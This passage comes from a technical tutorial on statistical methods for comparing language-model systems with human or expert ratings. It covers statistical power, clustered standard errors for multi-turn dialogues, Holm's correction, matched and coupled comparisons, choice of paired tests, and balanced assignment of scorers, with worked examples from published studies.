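| 63 | 0.18 | ±0.35 | 80% | 0.3% |
| 128 | 0.13 | ±0.25 | 98% | under 0.01% |

With eight questions per system, a study is about as likely to rank the systems wrongly as to detect the difference. Its minimum detectable difference is about 1.5 points, on a scale where the best and worst possible scores are only four points apart. But a developer who only needs to choose one system, and loses little by choosing wrongly, may find 32 questions enough, since the better system would score higher 98% of the time.

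Real studies are often too small by this standard. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. They also simulated studies, allowing for variation between items and scorers and for both kinds of interaction. With the variation found in most of their data sets, 100 items and three scorers gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, a fifth of the range. Even in a data set with little variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would have needed ten or more ratings per item.

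*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points out that texts from good models may differ less often, or more subtly, so finding the differences takes more human judgements.

The difference used for planning should be the smallest one that would matter to the people choosing a system. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the measured difference after the experiment, as some researchers do. That calculation adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an apparent power of about 50%.

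### Three chatbots and 223 conversations

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, provide a real example of an unmatched comparison. Thirteen trained judges talked to three chatbots about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and rated their own conversations. For each conversation, a website picked a random topic and a random chatbot, without telling the judge which one. The chatbots differed in the web pages they could draw on:

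| Chatbot's sources | Conversations | Mean satisfaction (1–4) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 2.67 | 0.82 |
| The five pages people clicked most for the topic | 71 | 2.92 | 0.84 |
| Five pages from a keyword search | 76 | 2.70 | 0.71 |

The chatbot with the most-clicked pages scored 0.25 points higher than the one without sources. The standard error of that difference is √(0.82²/76 + 0.84²/71) = 0.14, so the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.52. For its lead over the keyword-search chatbot, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.47. More than 70 conversations per chatbot were therefore not quite enough to show that better sources made users more satisfied. The minimum detectable difference was about 0.38 points.

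Part of the noise came from the topics, which the website drew at random, so one chatbot may have had easier topics than another. Judges could also reload the page if they couldn't have a meaningful conversation about a topic. Each judge rated 17 conversations on average, so harsher judges may have rated one chatbot more often than another. Hashemi and colleagues collected the sample to test a program that predicts individual judges' ratings, not to rank the chatbots.

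### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A significant difference found in a small study is probably an overestimate. Card and colleagues illustrate this with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 100 people has over 80% power to detect this preference, but a survey of 25 has only about 30%. At least 18 of the 25 people (72%) must prefer the same system for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The closest possible result to the true 65% would therefore not be significant, and any significant result in favor of the better system would overstate its popularity.

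The same happens in the invented data. With eight questions per system and a variance of 1.0, a lead must be at least 1.07 points to be significant. If A's true lead is 0.5, the significant results will average about 1.25 points, two and a half times the true lead, and about one in a hundred will favour B.

If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated differences, and small studies should report larger differences than large ones. Card and colleagues found only a slight tendency like this in their 117 comparisons, and it was weak enough to be due to chance. Significant results from small studies can be exaggerated even if they are never published, though. A developer who runs ten small internal tests and acts only on the significant results will also expect too much of the changes.

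### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The eight-question comparison gives a p-value of 0.33, so the difference between A and B is not statistically significant. This does not show that they perform equally well, because the interval includes a lead of a point and a half for A. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many comparisons of generative models would need far larger budgets than researchers usually have, and recommends treating inconclusive results as a sign of low statistical power rather than of equal quality.

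To show that two systems are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, and the whole confidence interval for the difference must then fall within that limit. If the limit is a quarter of a point in either direction and the variance is 1.0, this takes about 125 questions per system, even if the two means are identical. This matters most when a cheaper system is replacing a more expensive one, or when a safety change is not supposed to reduce quality. In such cases researchers hope to find no difference, and a small study will tend to find no significant difference even if one exists.

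### Thirty turns are not thirty observations

A study that scores every turn in eight 30-turn dialogues can report 240 scores per system. Those scores are not independent, because they come in groups of 30 from the same dialogue.

Suppose someone copies each score in the invented table onto all 30 turns of its dialogue. The copies add no information, but if we apply the ordinary formula as if all 240 were separate observations, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and A's lead appears to be nearly six standard errors.

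Real turns are not copies, so the size of the error depends on how similar they are. If each dialogue has *m* turns, and any two turns of the same dialogue have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent turns. This factor is the *design effect*, and it follows from the same reasoning as the earlier formula for averaging correlated criteria. With 30 turns and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 240 turns are then worth about 25 independent ones, and the ordinary standard error is less than a third of what it should be.

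Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates affects the noise in a model's score on maths problems. Each template produces different versions of a problem by changing the names and numbers. A small language model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so it contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and only 51% in the second.

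If researchers already have the data, they can estimate the effect from the scores themselves. The *clustered standard error* starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (score − mean) × (other score − mean).

Here *n* is the total number of scores, and the sum runs over all pairs within each group, counting each pair twice. If two turns of a dialogue both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If the turns' scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

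Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in groups:

| Test | What the questions in a group share | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same maths problem in different languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, but the standard error tripled for DROP and hardly changed for RACE-H. This is probably partly because DROP has more questions per passage, about 16 compared with between three and four for RACE-H.

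The clustered formula tends to give too small a value when there are few groups, which is a problem for expert scoring. For the copied scores it gives 0.47 instead of 0.5, but the shortfall can be much larger. When Qiu used a related method, drawing whole templates at random from a sample of ten, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval to match. A team that tests new versions of a system on the same kinds of question could do the same.

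A simpler solution for dialogues is to average the scores within each dialogue group first. The calculation for A and B did this, and it used the *t* multiplier because there were only eight groups.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) analysed 202 conversations between people and language models, with 66 automatic measures for each turn and labels for manipulative behaviour. When the analysis treated turns as independent, 65 links between measures and labels were significant. Of these, 30 were no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the connections between turns and drew whole conversations at random. One of the four users supplied 79% of the data, so the share that lost significance may be unusual. The size of the problem varied across other collections, so a study can't assume it is small without checking. On three public collections of conversations, at most about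 5% of findings lost significance, but on a collection of counselling dialogues, intervals typically became 1.7 times as wide when Schessl drew whole recordings instead of single utterances.

### Three scorers are not three observations either

If three scorers read the same eight dialogues, the design effect also applies to their 24 scores, with scorers in place of turns. The correlation between two scorers on the same dialogue is the reliability of a single scorer. With the audiology study's figure of 0.57, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.57 = 2.14, so the 24 scores are as informative as about 11 dialogues each scored once. More scorers could raise this to at most 8/0.57, or about 14, because they don't reduce the chance variation from which questions the study asked.

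For a separate set of conversations with a simulated user, for example, Hashemi and colleagues had three judges rate each of 50 conversations per system. They calculated the standard error from about 148 ratings per system, as if all the ratings were independent. If the judges always agreed, the correct standard error would be √3, or about 1.7, times as large. The main result holds either way, since the chatbot without sources scored 2.3 for satisfaction and the one with the most-clicked pages scored 3.1. Smaller gaps in the same table, such as 3.1 against 2.9, are less certain than the reported standard errors suggest.

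Scores from the same person are also related, because that person's habits affect every dialogue they score. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares analyses that track each rater across items with analyses that don't. Tracking raters gave higher p-values and raised the number of raters needed, from 40 to 100 on one data set. Results from a panel of only four experts may therefore reflect those four more than experts in general, however many dialogues they score.

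### Testing several criteria

Each additional criterion adds another chance of a false finding. If two systems are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. The chance that five independent tests all find no difference is 0.95⁵ = 0.77, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one false finding. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Three systems make three pairs, so comparing them on five criteria already takes 15 tests.

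Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. It works as follows for *k* tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its limit. Only the results before it count as significant.

Hashemi and colleagues' 223 conversations can serve as an example. The judges answered nine questions about each conversation. From the published means and standard deviations, an unmatched comparison between the chatbot with the most-clicked pages and the one with keyword-search pages gives four p-values below 0.05:

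| Question about the conversation | p-value | Holm's limit | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the citations support the claims? | 0.002 | 0.05/9 = 0.0056 | Yes |
| Could the sources answer the user's questions? | 0.007 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | No |
| Do claims have citations? | 0.024 | – | No |
| Did the chatbot cite the best sources? | 0.026 | – | No |

Only the result on whether citations support the claims remains significant after the correction. The correction has to cover every test the researchers ran, including the five here with p-values above 0.05. If they had left those out and corrected for only four tests, all four results would have been significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies the correction to all comparisons, not just those a user might want to report.

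Criteria are rarely independent, and correlation between them lowers the chance of at least one false finding. If five criteria were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test with a 5% chance of a false finding. If each pair has a correlation of 0.7, the chance of at least one false finding is about 15%. Holm's correction still works when criteria are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. This probably applies to the four citation questions, because better sources would improve the answers to all of them. The table does not show that three of the four differences are not real.

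However, because scores on the four questions are correlated, four significant results may be one result repeated. If the chatbot with the most-clicked pages had happened to get favorable topics, it would probably have scored better on all four questions, and their agreement would have looked like strong confirmation.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. If each of five criteria has to pass a test at the 1% level, detecting a half-point difference with 80% power takes about 94 questions per system instead of 63. A small study can avoid much of this loss by naming one main criterion, testing only that one at the 5% level and presenting the others as suggestions for further work. Researchers have to choose the main criterion before anyone has seen the scores, because picking the one with the largest gap afterwards amounts to testing all of them.

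## Asking every system the same questions

Systems A and B answered the same eight questions, but the calculations so far have treated their scores as two unrelated samples, which wastes information. If question 8 is hard for any system, it lowers both averages and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A matched analysis subtracts B's score from A's on each question and uses only the differences.

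### Why the noise shrinks

Subtraction removes the question's difficulty, but the system-by-question interaction, chance in generating the dialogues and errors in scoring them all remain.

The size of the gain depends on the *covariance*, which is positive when two systems tend to do well on the same questions. Write *a* for the distance between A's score on a question and A's mean, and *b* for the same distance for B. The covariance is the average of *a* × *b*. The difference between the two scores lies *a* − *b* from its own mean, and squaring this gives

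(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*.

Averaged over questions, the three terms become two variances and a covariance. The mean of *n* differences has 1/*n* of the variance of a single one, so

variance of the mean difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)] / *n*.

If the systems answer different questions, the covariance is zero. If they answer the same ones, and both have variance *v* and correlation *r*, the covariance is *rv* and the formula becomes

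2*v*(1 − *r*) / *n*.

Matching therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*. The correlation in the invented data is 0.5, so the variance should halve. These are the differences:

| Test question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score minus B's | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The differences average 0.5, the same lead as before. Their squared distances from 0.5 add up to 7, and dividing by 7 gives a variance of 1.0, compared with 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 when the systems answer different questions. The standard error is √(1.0/8) = 0.354.

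| | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of A's lead | 0.50 | 0.354 |
| 95% interval | −0.57 to 1.57 | −0.34 to 1.34 |
| p-value | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| If A is really half a point better: | | |
| Chance that B comes out ahead | 16% | 8% |
| Power with eight questions | 15% | 23% |
| Questions per system for 80% power | 63 | 32 |

Matching the questions halved the variance without adding any dialogues, but eight questions are still too few. The interval includes zero, and the minimum detectable difference fell only from about 1.5 points to about 1.2.

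Matching reduces the work more when good test questions are hard to write. Testing two systems on 63 different questions each requires 126 questions and 126 dialogues, while a matched test requires 32 questions and 64 dialogues.

### How much matching helps in practice

The next table keeps the variance at 1.0 and the true lead at half a point, and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation | Variance compared with different questions | Standard error, eight questions | Chance that B comes out ahead | Questions for 80% power |
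|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 130% | 0.57 | 19% | 82 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 16% | 63 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.42 | 12% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.35 | 8% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.27 | 3% | 19 |

The last column uses the formula for large studies. Allowing for the *t* distribution adds one or two questions to each figure.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. By the table, matching would save between 30% and 70% of the questions. But most benchmarks have an answer key, whereas experts' scores contain errors that lower the correlation. If the real quality of two systems' dialogues correlated at 0.7, and one expert's scores had a reliability of 0.57, the scores would correlate at only 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.40. With two experts and a reliability of 0.73, they would correlate at 0.51.

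A small pilot estimates the correlation poorly. The 95% interval around the 0.5 in the invented data runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the main study might need anywhere from 7 to more than 80 questions. Planning for a modest correlation, such as 0.3, is safer.

### When matching gains nothing or does harm

Matching the questions cannot help much if difficulty hardly affects the scores. This can happen because the questions are all about equally hard, or because the quality of a system's answers varies too much from one attempt to the next. In the EVA-Bench tests of voice agents, for example, the scenario accounted for at most 21% of the variance in how well an agent moved a call forward, so the correlation between two such agents' scores could not exceed about 0.21.

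If the two systems' scores are uncorrelated, matching slightly widens the interval in a small study. Eight differences provide less information about the variance than 16 separate scores, so the *t* multiplier rises from 2.14 to 2.36. Matching narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.18 with eight questions, or 0.04 with 32.

Matching increases the noise if one system does well on the questions that the other does badly on. Suppose A specialises in medicine and B in law. On two medical and two legal questions, A scores 4, 4, 2 and 2, while B scores 2, 2, 4 and 4. The correlation is −1, and the differences of 2, 2, −2 and −2 have twice the variance that separate questions would give. It is best to compare the systems within each field, because an average over both would hide the most important difference between them.

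Matching questions across systems is a form of *blocking*, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s. The experimenter groups similar units and compares treatments within each group. For example, to find out whether a new shoe sole lasts longer, a researcher can give each volunteer one new sole and one ordinary one, so that how much the volunteer walks affects both soles.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether blocking can ever reduce precision. Pashley and Miratrix (2020), in *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, show that it depends on how the blocks arise. Blocking does no harm if the researcher samples a fixed number of units from each of several known strata, such as age groups. It may reduce precision if the blocks occur naturally and the researcher samples them whole, as with pairs of twins, and test questions are closer to this second case. Pashley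 and Miratrix conclude that any loss of precision is usually small and the possible gain large, but they advise against blocking on things that are unlikely to affect the outcome.

They also warn against analysing a blocked experiment as if it were unblocked, which many researchers consider the cautious choice. Ignoring the blocking is cautious when the correlation is positive. For the medical and legal systems the correlation is negative, so it would make the standard error about 30% too small.

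### Matched comparisons of language models

Miller set out the matched analysis for language models in 2024. He recommends publishing the mean difference, its standard error and the correlation for every pair of models. If a paper gives only each system's own standard error and the correlation, readers can still work out the matched one:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B).

For A and B, this is √(0.125 + 0.125 − 0.125) = 0.354, as before.

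Miller's illustration contains an arithmetical error. He assumes that two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each a variance of 1/12, and that their correlation is 0.5, which gives a covariance of 1/24. If the models answer different questions, the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. If they answer the same questions, his formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, which is half as large. The paper gives 1/9 instead, a reduction of one third.

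Miller uses the 1/9 again when he calculates sample size, and finds that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. The correct figure is about 727. He has posted only one version of the paper, from November 2024, so the error remains. It makes matching look less useful than it is, and anyone who relied on it would have run a larger test than necessary.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the gain on real tests. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with two models that each solve about half of them:

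| Analysis | Smallest gap that would be significant |
|---|---|
| Unmatched, one answer per problem | 12 percentage points |
| Unmatched, average of many answers | 8 |
| Matched, one answer per problem | 8 |
| Matched, average of many answers | 2–4 |

Asking every system the same questions removes the noise from differences in question difficulty, and averaging removes the noise from random variation in the answers. With both, little noise remains except the system-by-question interaction. These gaps would only just reach a p-value of 0.05, and the true gap would have to be about 1.4 times as large to be detected with 80% power.

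Wang also found that on tests with right-or-wrong answers, the variance of the matched difference between two systems of similar ability is usually close to the variance of one system's scores. Without matching, the variance of the difference would be twice as large, so this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two systems' scores. Wang explains this with a simple model in which both systems have the same chance of success on each question, and most questions are either very easy or very hard for them. Half of the variance in a system's scores then comes from question difficulty, which matching removes, and half from luck.

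When systems were compared on the same 500 maths problems, with about 1,000 answers to each, the standard error from the choice of problems was usually less than half the standard error from chance variation in the answers. This is a reason to consider repeating dialogues, although experts cannot score 1,000 versions of each.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right-or-wrong answers, and he says the findings may not extend to other kinds of test. Even these tests included exceptions, such as multiple-choice questions on which models did little better than chance. A correlation of 0.5 for expert-scored dialogues is therefore a guess until someone measures it.

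A matched standard error applies to the difference between two systems, so a chart with a separate error bar for each system cannot show it. Two bars may overlap even when the matched difference is clear. Some leaderboards avoid this problem by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. Wang points out that this can fail in principle, because two similar models may differ erratically from the baseline but little from each other.

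### Matching the randomness as well

Researchers can sometimes match some of the randomness in the answers, as well as the questions. To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave different models the same random numbers in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, which in practice means running the models with the same random seed. Two identical copies of a model would then write identical answers.

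Sharing random numbers changes only how the models' answers are paired. Each model still gives every possible answer as often as before, so its long-run average score stays the same. If the sharing makes the models succeed and fail together more often, the covariance of their scores rises and, by the formula above, the variance of the difference falls. On tests of general knowledge, maths and programming, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

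The method should work best for similar models, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same one. It also assumes that the models share a token vocabulary, and researchers must control the sampler, which they cannot do through an ordinary chatbot website. The gain probably fades over a long dialogue, because once two replies differ, the same random numbers apply to different sentences.

Coupling can change the results of side-by-side judgement. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that it can change the ranking of three or more models, even with unlimited data. A win rate depends on which answers are paired, while a difference in average scores does not. Suppose that two systems, C and D, each score 1, 2 or 3 equally often. If their answers are paired at random, neither has an advantage. But if C's 1 is always paired with D's 2, C's 2 with D's 3 and C's 3 with D's 1, D wins two comparisons out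 of three, although both systems average 2.

### Choosing a test for matched scores

Four common tests give three different p-values for the same eight differences:

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired *t*-test | The size of each difference, with a normal distribution assumed | 0.20 |
| Permutation test | The size of each difference | 0.27 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The rank of each difference by size | 0.27 |
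| Sign test | Only which system won each question | 0.45 |

The *paired t-test* divides the mean difference by its standard error, which here gives 0.5/0.354 = 1.41. It uses the most information, but in a small study it can be unreliable if the differences are far from normally distributed.

The *permutation test* needs no such assumption. If A and B were interchangeable, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The seven nonzero differences have 2⁷ = 128 possible sign combinations. In 34 of them, one system leads by at least half a point on average, so the p-value is 34/128 = 0.27. In 16 of those 34, the lead is exactly half a point. Such ties are common with coarse scores and are the main reason this p-value is higher than the *t*-test's.

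The *signed-rank test* replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks, so that a single huge difference cannot dominate. The three differences of half a point share rank 2, the two of one point share rank 4.5, and the largest two get ranks 6 and 7. The ranks of A's wins add up to 21.5 and those of B's to 6.5. Again, 34 of the 128 combinations are at least this lopsided.

The *sign test* compares a 5–2 split with seven tosses of a fair coin, which would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. It suits side-by-side judgements, but when scores are available it ignores the size of the differences between them.

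The sign test also measures only how often one system beats another, not by how much. Suppose that A beats B by half a point on seven questions and loses the eighth by 3.5 points because A gives dangerous advice. The average difference is zero, but the sign test counts seven wins to one and gives a p-value of 0.07. It is therefore a poor choice for someone who cares about rare disasters.

With very few questions, the last three tests cannot give a significant result. Even if A wins on all five questions, the p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.06. Six wins out of six give 0.03.

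Wang shows that for right-or-wrong scores, the sign test, the bootstrap and the ordinary standard error agree in large samples. All three then amount to dividing the difference between wins and losses by the square root of their sum. This approximation can mislead in small samples. For A's five wins and two losses, it gives a p-value of 0.26, but the exact value is 0.45.

Researchers should choose the test before they see the scores, because trying all four and reporting the smallest p-value is a hidden form of multiple testing. For expert scores, a sensible choice is to report the *t* interval, which shows the size of the lead, and use a permutation test as a check. *evalci* includes a matched permutation test. Its example ranks nine models by their scores on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction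 for all 36 possible pairs.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because different wordings of the same question belong together in a matched analysis. It also uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model as if they came from two different models. A sound method should usually find no significant difference between them.

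### When conversations diverge

Even when two systems start from the same test question, their conversations soon diverge. The matched analysis is still valid because each question still yields one difference in scores. But as the conversations diverge, the correlation between the two systems' scores is likely to fall, and matching then helps less.

Researchers can keep more of the conversation the same, at some cost in realism:

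| Method | What every system gets | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted follow-ups | The same user messages, in the same order | A user who reacts to what the system wrote |
| Fixed history | The same conversation up to the reply that scorers judge | The consequences of a system's own earlier replies |
| Simulated user | The same facts and goals, from the same program | The behaviour of real people |
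| Actor playing a set scenario | The same facts and goals, from the same person | A real need for help |

*Scripted follow-ups* take little work and are easy to repeat. They work well when the next message makes sense whatever the system has said, such as "Can you explain that more simply?" But when a good system would ask a question, a script can't answer it, so a system that guesses may score higher than one that asks.

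*HEART* uses 300 *fixed histories* from emotional-support conversations between crowdworkers. Most stop where the person seeking help has revealed distress or asked what to do. Each model wrote only the next reply, in one to three sentences, as did three people from a pool of twelve. Five human judges compared each pair of replies without knowing who had written them. In comparisons between a model and a person, they preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%. The remaining 17.4% were ties, although the paper elsewhere describes the task as a forced choice.

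This design matches test conditions very closely, but no system has to build trust, remember what it said or recover from its own mistake. The team acknowledges that people may prefer a reply that does little to help. Twenty of the histories are also partly artificial. A language model rewrote the help-seeker's messages to test how systems handle hostility, but not the supporter's, which were originally replies to a calmer person.

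A *simulated user* can answer whatever the system asks, as the simulated patient did in the audiology study. But its wording will vary from run to run, and it may be more patient and articulate than a real user. If it reveals an important symptom to one system sooner than to the other, this adds noise that matching cannot remove.

*Actors* add voice, appearance and human reactions to a test. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested AI co-clinician, a Google system that examines patients over a video call. Ten hospital doctors in training played the patients in 20 scenarios. Each scenario's script listed what the patient should volunteer and what to reveal only if asked.

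The actor played the scenario four times in random order, once each with AI co-clinician, a simpler version of it, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and one of three experienced physicians. A second actor repeated ten of the scenarios with all four, for a total of 120 consultations, or 30 for each. After every call, the actor scored it from 1 to 5 on 14 general criteria, and against a checklist written for that scenario.

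The team analysed the scores with a regression that estimated a separate effect for each scenario and each actor. Like subtraction, this removes the effects of how hard the scenario was and how harshly the actor scored before comparing the systems. On the checklists, the physicians scored 73% for physical examination, AI co-clinician 51% and GPT-Realtime 18%. For triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care), the physicians and AI co-clinician both scored 92%.

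All the systems faced the same scenarios, but not under the same conditions. GPT-Realtime cannot take in continuous video, so the team let it request still images, which may explain part of its low score for physical examination. The authors are current or former employees of Google's parent company.

This study shows a clear system-by-question interaction. In 140 comparisons between the physicians and AI co-clinician (seven areas in each of 20 scenarios), the physicians did better in 72, AI co-clinician did better in 19, and 49 were equal. A different set of scenarios could therefore have produced a noticeably different gap.

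The interaction also means that the 30 consultations per system amount to something closer to 20 independent observations. A scenario that suits AI co-clinician probably does so for both actors who play it, and the regression removes the scenario's general difficulty but not this shared advantage.

Shah and colleagues used the ten scenarios repeated with a different actor to check whether both actors' scores ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

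| Criterion | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|
| **Scenario checklist** | |
| Total score | 0.92 |
| History-taking | 0.88 |
| Warning signs | 0.71 |
| Physical examination | 0.71 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.55 |
| Triage | 0.55 |
| **General criteria** | |
| Asking about family history | 0.86 |
| Sensible list of possible diagnoses | 0.71 |
| Suitable management plan | 0.64 |
| Empathy | 0.44 |
| Structured explanation | 0.23 |
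| Clear explanation | 0.14 |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | −0.06 |

The ranking was most repeatable for criteria an actor could check off, such as whether the doctor asked about family history. For clear explanation and handling of the patient's concerns, a second actor's ranking was almost unrelated to the first's. A study that used only those two criteria would have shown little about which system was better, however carefully it matched the scenarios.

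Each actor scored their own call, so this differs from ordinary agreement between scorers, who judge the same recording. A low figure may come from different acting, different answers by the system or different standards. A high figure may partly reflect shared expectations, since the actors knew when they were talking to a physician. With only three places in the ranking, two actors can also agree easily when one system is very weak.

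The actors also made the consultations easier than real ones. They were doctors, so they probably followed instructions for a physical examination precisely and described their symptoms in clinical terms. None of them was actually ill or worried. Shah and colleagues cite a trial of another medical chatbot in which real patients rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had.

For most expert panels, a simulated user or a trained actor is the best compromise for testing a skill that takes several turns to show, such as taking a medical history. A fixed conversation history is better for testing a single difficult moment, such as the reply to a disclosure of self-harm, because scorers can read many more examples in the same time.

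### The same questions can still be the wrong ones

Matching makes a comparison fair on the questions in the test, but those questions may not resemble what users will ask. Suppose that questions 4 and 7 in the invented data are about law and the other six are about medicine. A leads by an average of 0.92 points in medicine, and B leads by 0.75 in law. A's overall lead of half a point depends on the test having three medical questions for every legal one. If users ask about both fields equally often, A's expected lead shrinks to 0.08 points, and if more than 55% of their questions are about law, B is the better choice.

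Shah and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which sight and sound matter for the diagnosis. That was right for testing a video system, but they note that this choice may have favoured physicians and video systems over text-only chatbots. The results do not show how the systems would compare on a typical day's patients.

Developers often test successive versions of two models on one fixed set of questions and plot the scores as two curves. Wang points out that if one curve stays above the other, this is evidence that the gap isn't due to luck in the answers, but the choice of questions could still have favoured one model by chance. Drawing the questions at random from those users ask would deal with this problem and also make the test relevant to actual use. Where that is impossible, researchers can at least decide in advance how many questions to ask on each topic, and report the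 differences by topic.

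## Giving each scorer every system's answer to the same question

Matched questions cancel out differences in difficulty but not differences between scorers. If a strict expert scores most of system A's dialogues and a lenient one scores most of system B's, the difference in strictness will look like a difference between the systems.

Suppose two experts differ only in severity, and just one of them scores each dialogue. The strict expert gives half a point less than the table of eight questions shows, and the lenient one gives half a point more. The strict expert scores A on questions 1–6 and B on questions 7 and 8, and the lenient expert scores the rest. Because the strict expert scores 75% of A's dialogues but only 25% of B's, A's average falls from 3.5 to 3.25 and B's rises from 3.0 to 3.25. The assignment has biased the comparison by half a point in B's favour, cancelling A's lead.

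The false gap is the difference in severity multiplied by the difference between the strict expert's shares of the two systems' answers, here 1 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5. It does not depend on the number of questions. With 800 questions and the same split, the gap would still be half a point, but the standard error would be tiny, so the wrong answer would look certain.

Such a split can happen by chance. *Pearmut* describes a setting in which all scorers draw their next item at random from a common pool, and warns that a pessimistic scorer may see one model more often than the others. If a coin toss decides which of the two experts scores each of the 16 dialogues, the false gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. This adds 0.0625 to the variance of A's measured lead, half of the 0.125 that matching the questions removed.

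### Three ways to assign the dialogues

The table defines three assignments and applies each to the same two experts. The standard errors come from the eight question-by-question differences.

| Assignment | Rule | What the strict expert scores | A's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | Any dialogue can go to any scorer | A on 1–6, B on 7–8 | 0.0 | 0.35 |
| Balanced by system | Each scorer gets equally many dialogues from every system, but perhaps on different questions | A on 1–4, B on 5–8 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
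| Grouped by question | One scorer gets every system's dialogue on a question | A and B on 1–4 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Without grouping, the lead is wrong but the standard error is no larger than usual, so readers can't detect the problem from these two figures.

Balancing by system gives the right lead, but differences in the experts' severity make the gap between A and B vary more from question to question. They lower A's score by a point relative to B's on four questions and raise it by a point on the other four. Simply subtracting one system's score from the other's leaves this variation in, though a regression that estimates each expert's severity could remove it.

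Grouping answers by question solves both problems. The strict expert lowers A's and B's scores on a question equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of severity. It also removes the effect of an expert's dislike of a topic, if that dislike affects both systems equally. It doesn't remove the system-by-scorer interaction, such as one expert's preference for B's brief style.

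Grouping does not require side-by-side judgement. The expert can still read and score one dialogue at a time.

### Testing the assignments with simulated studies

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compared the three assignments on translations of 181 English documents. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Seven translators assessed 15 systems for German, and six assessed 13 for Chinese. Each set included one human translation, counted as a system.

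Three translators each scored every system's output on every document, which produced nearly 140,000 scores for single segments (usually one sentence each). The team could then simulate many smaller studies by choosing which translator's score to use for each output. The simulations assigned translators to outputs in different ways, so the team could see how often studies with the same design agreed.

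Their measure, *stable ranking probability*, is the chance that a repeat study keeps the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original study. The differences don't have to be significant again, but a single reversed pair counts as a failure, and 15 systems make 105 pairs. Riley and colleagues chose a strict measure because many systems were so far apart that almost any study would separate them. An ordinary correlation between rankings would mostly reflect those easy pairs.

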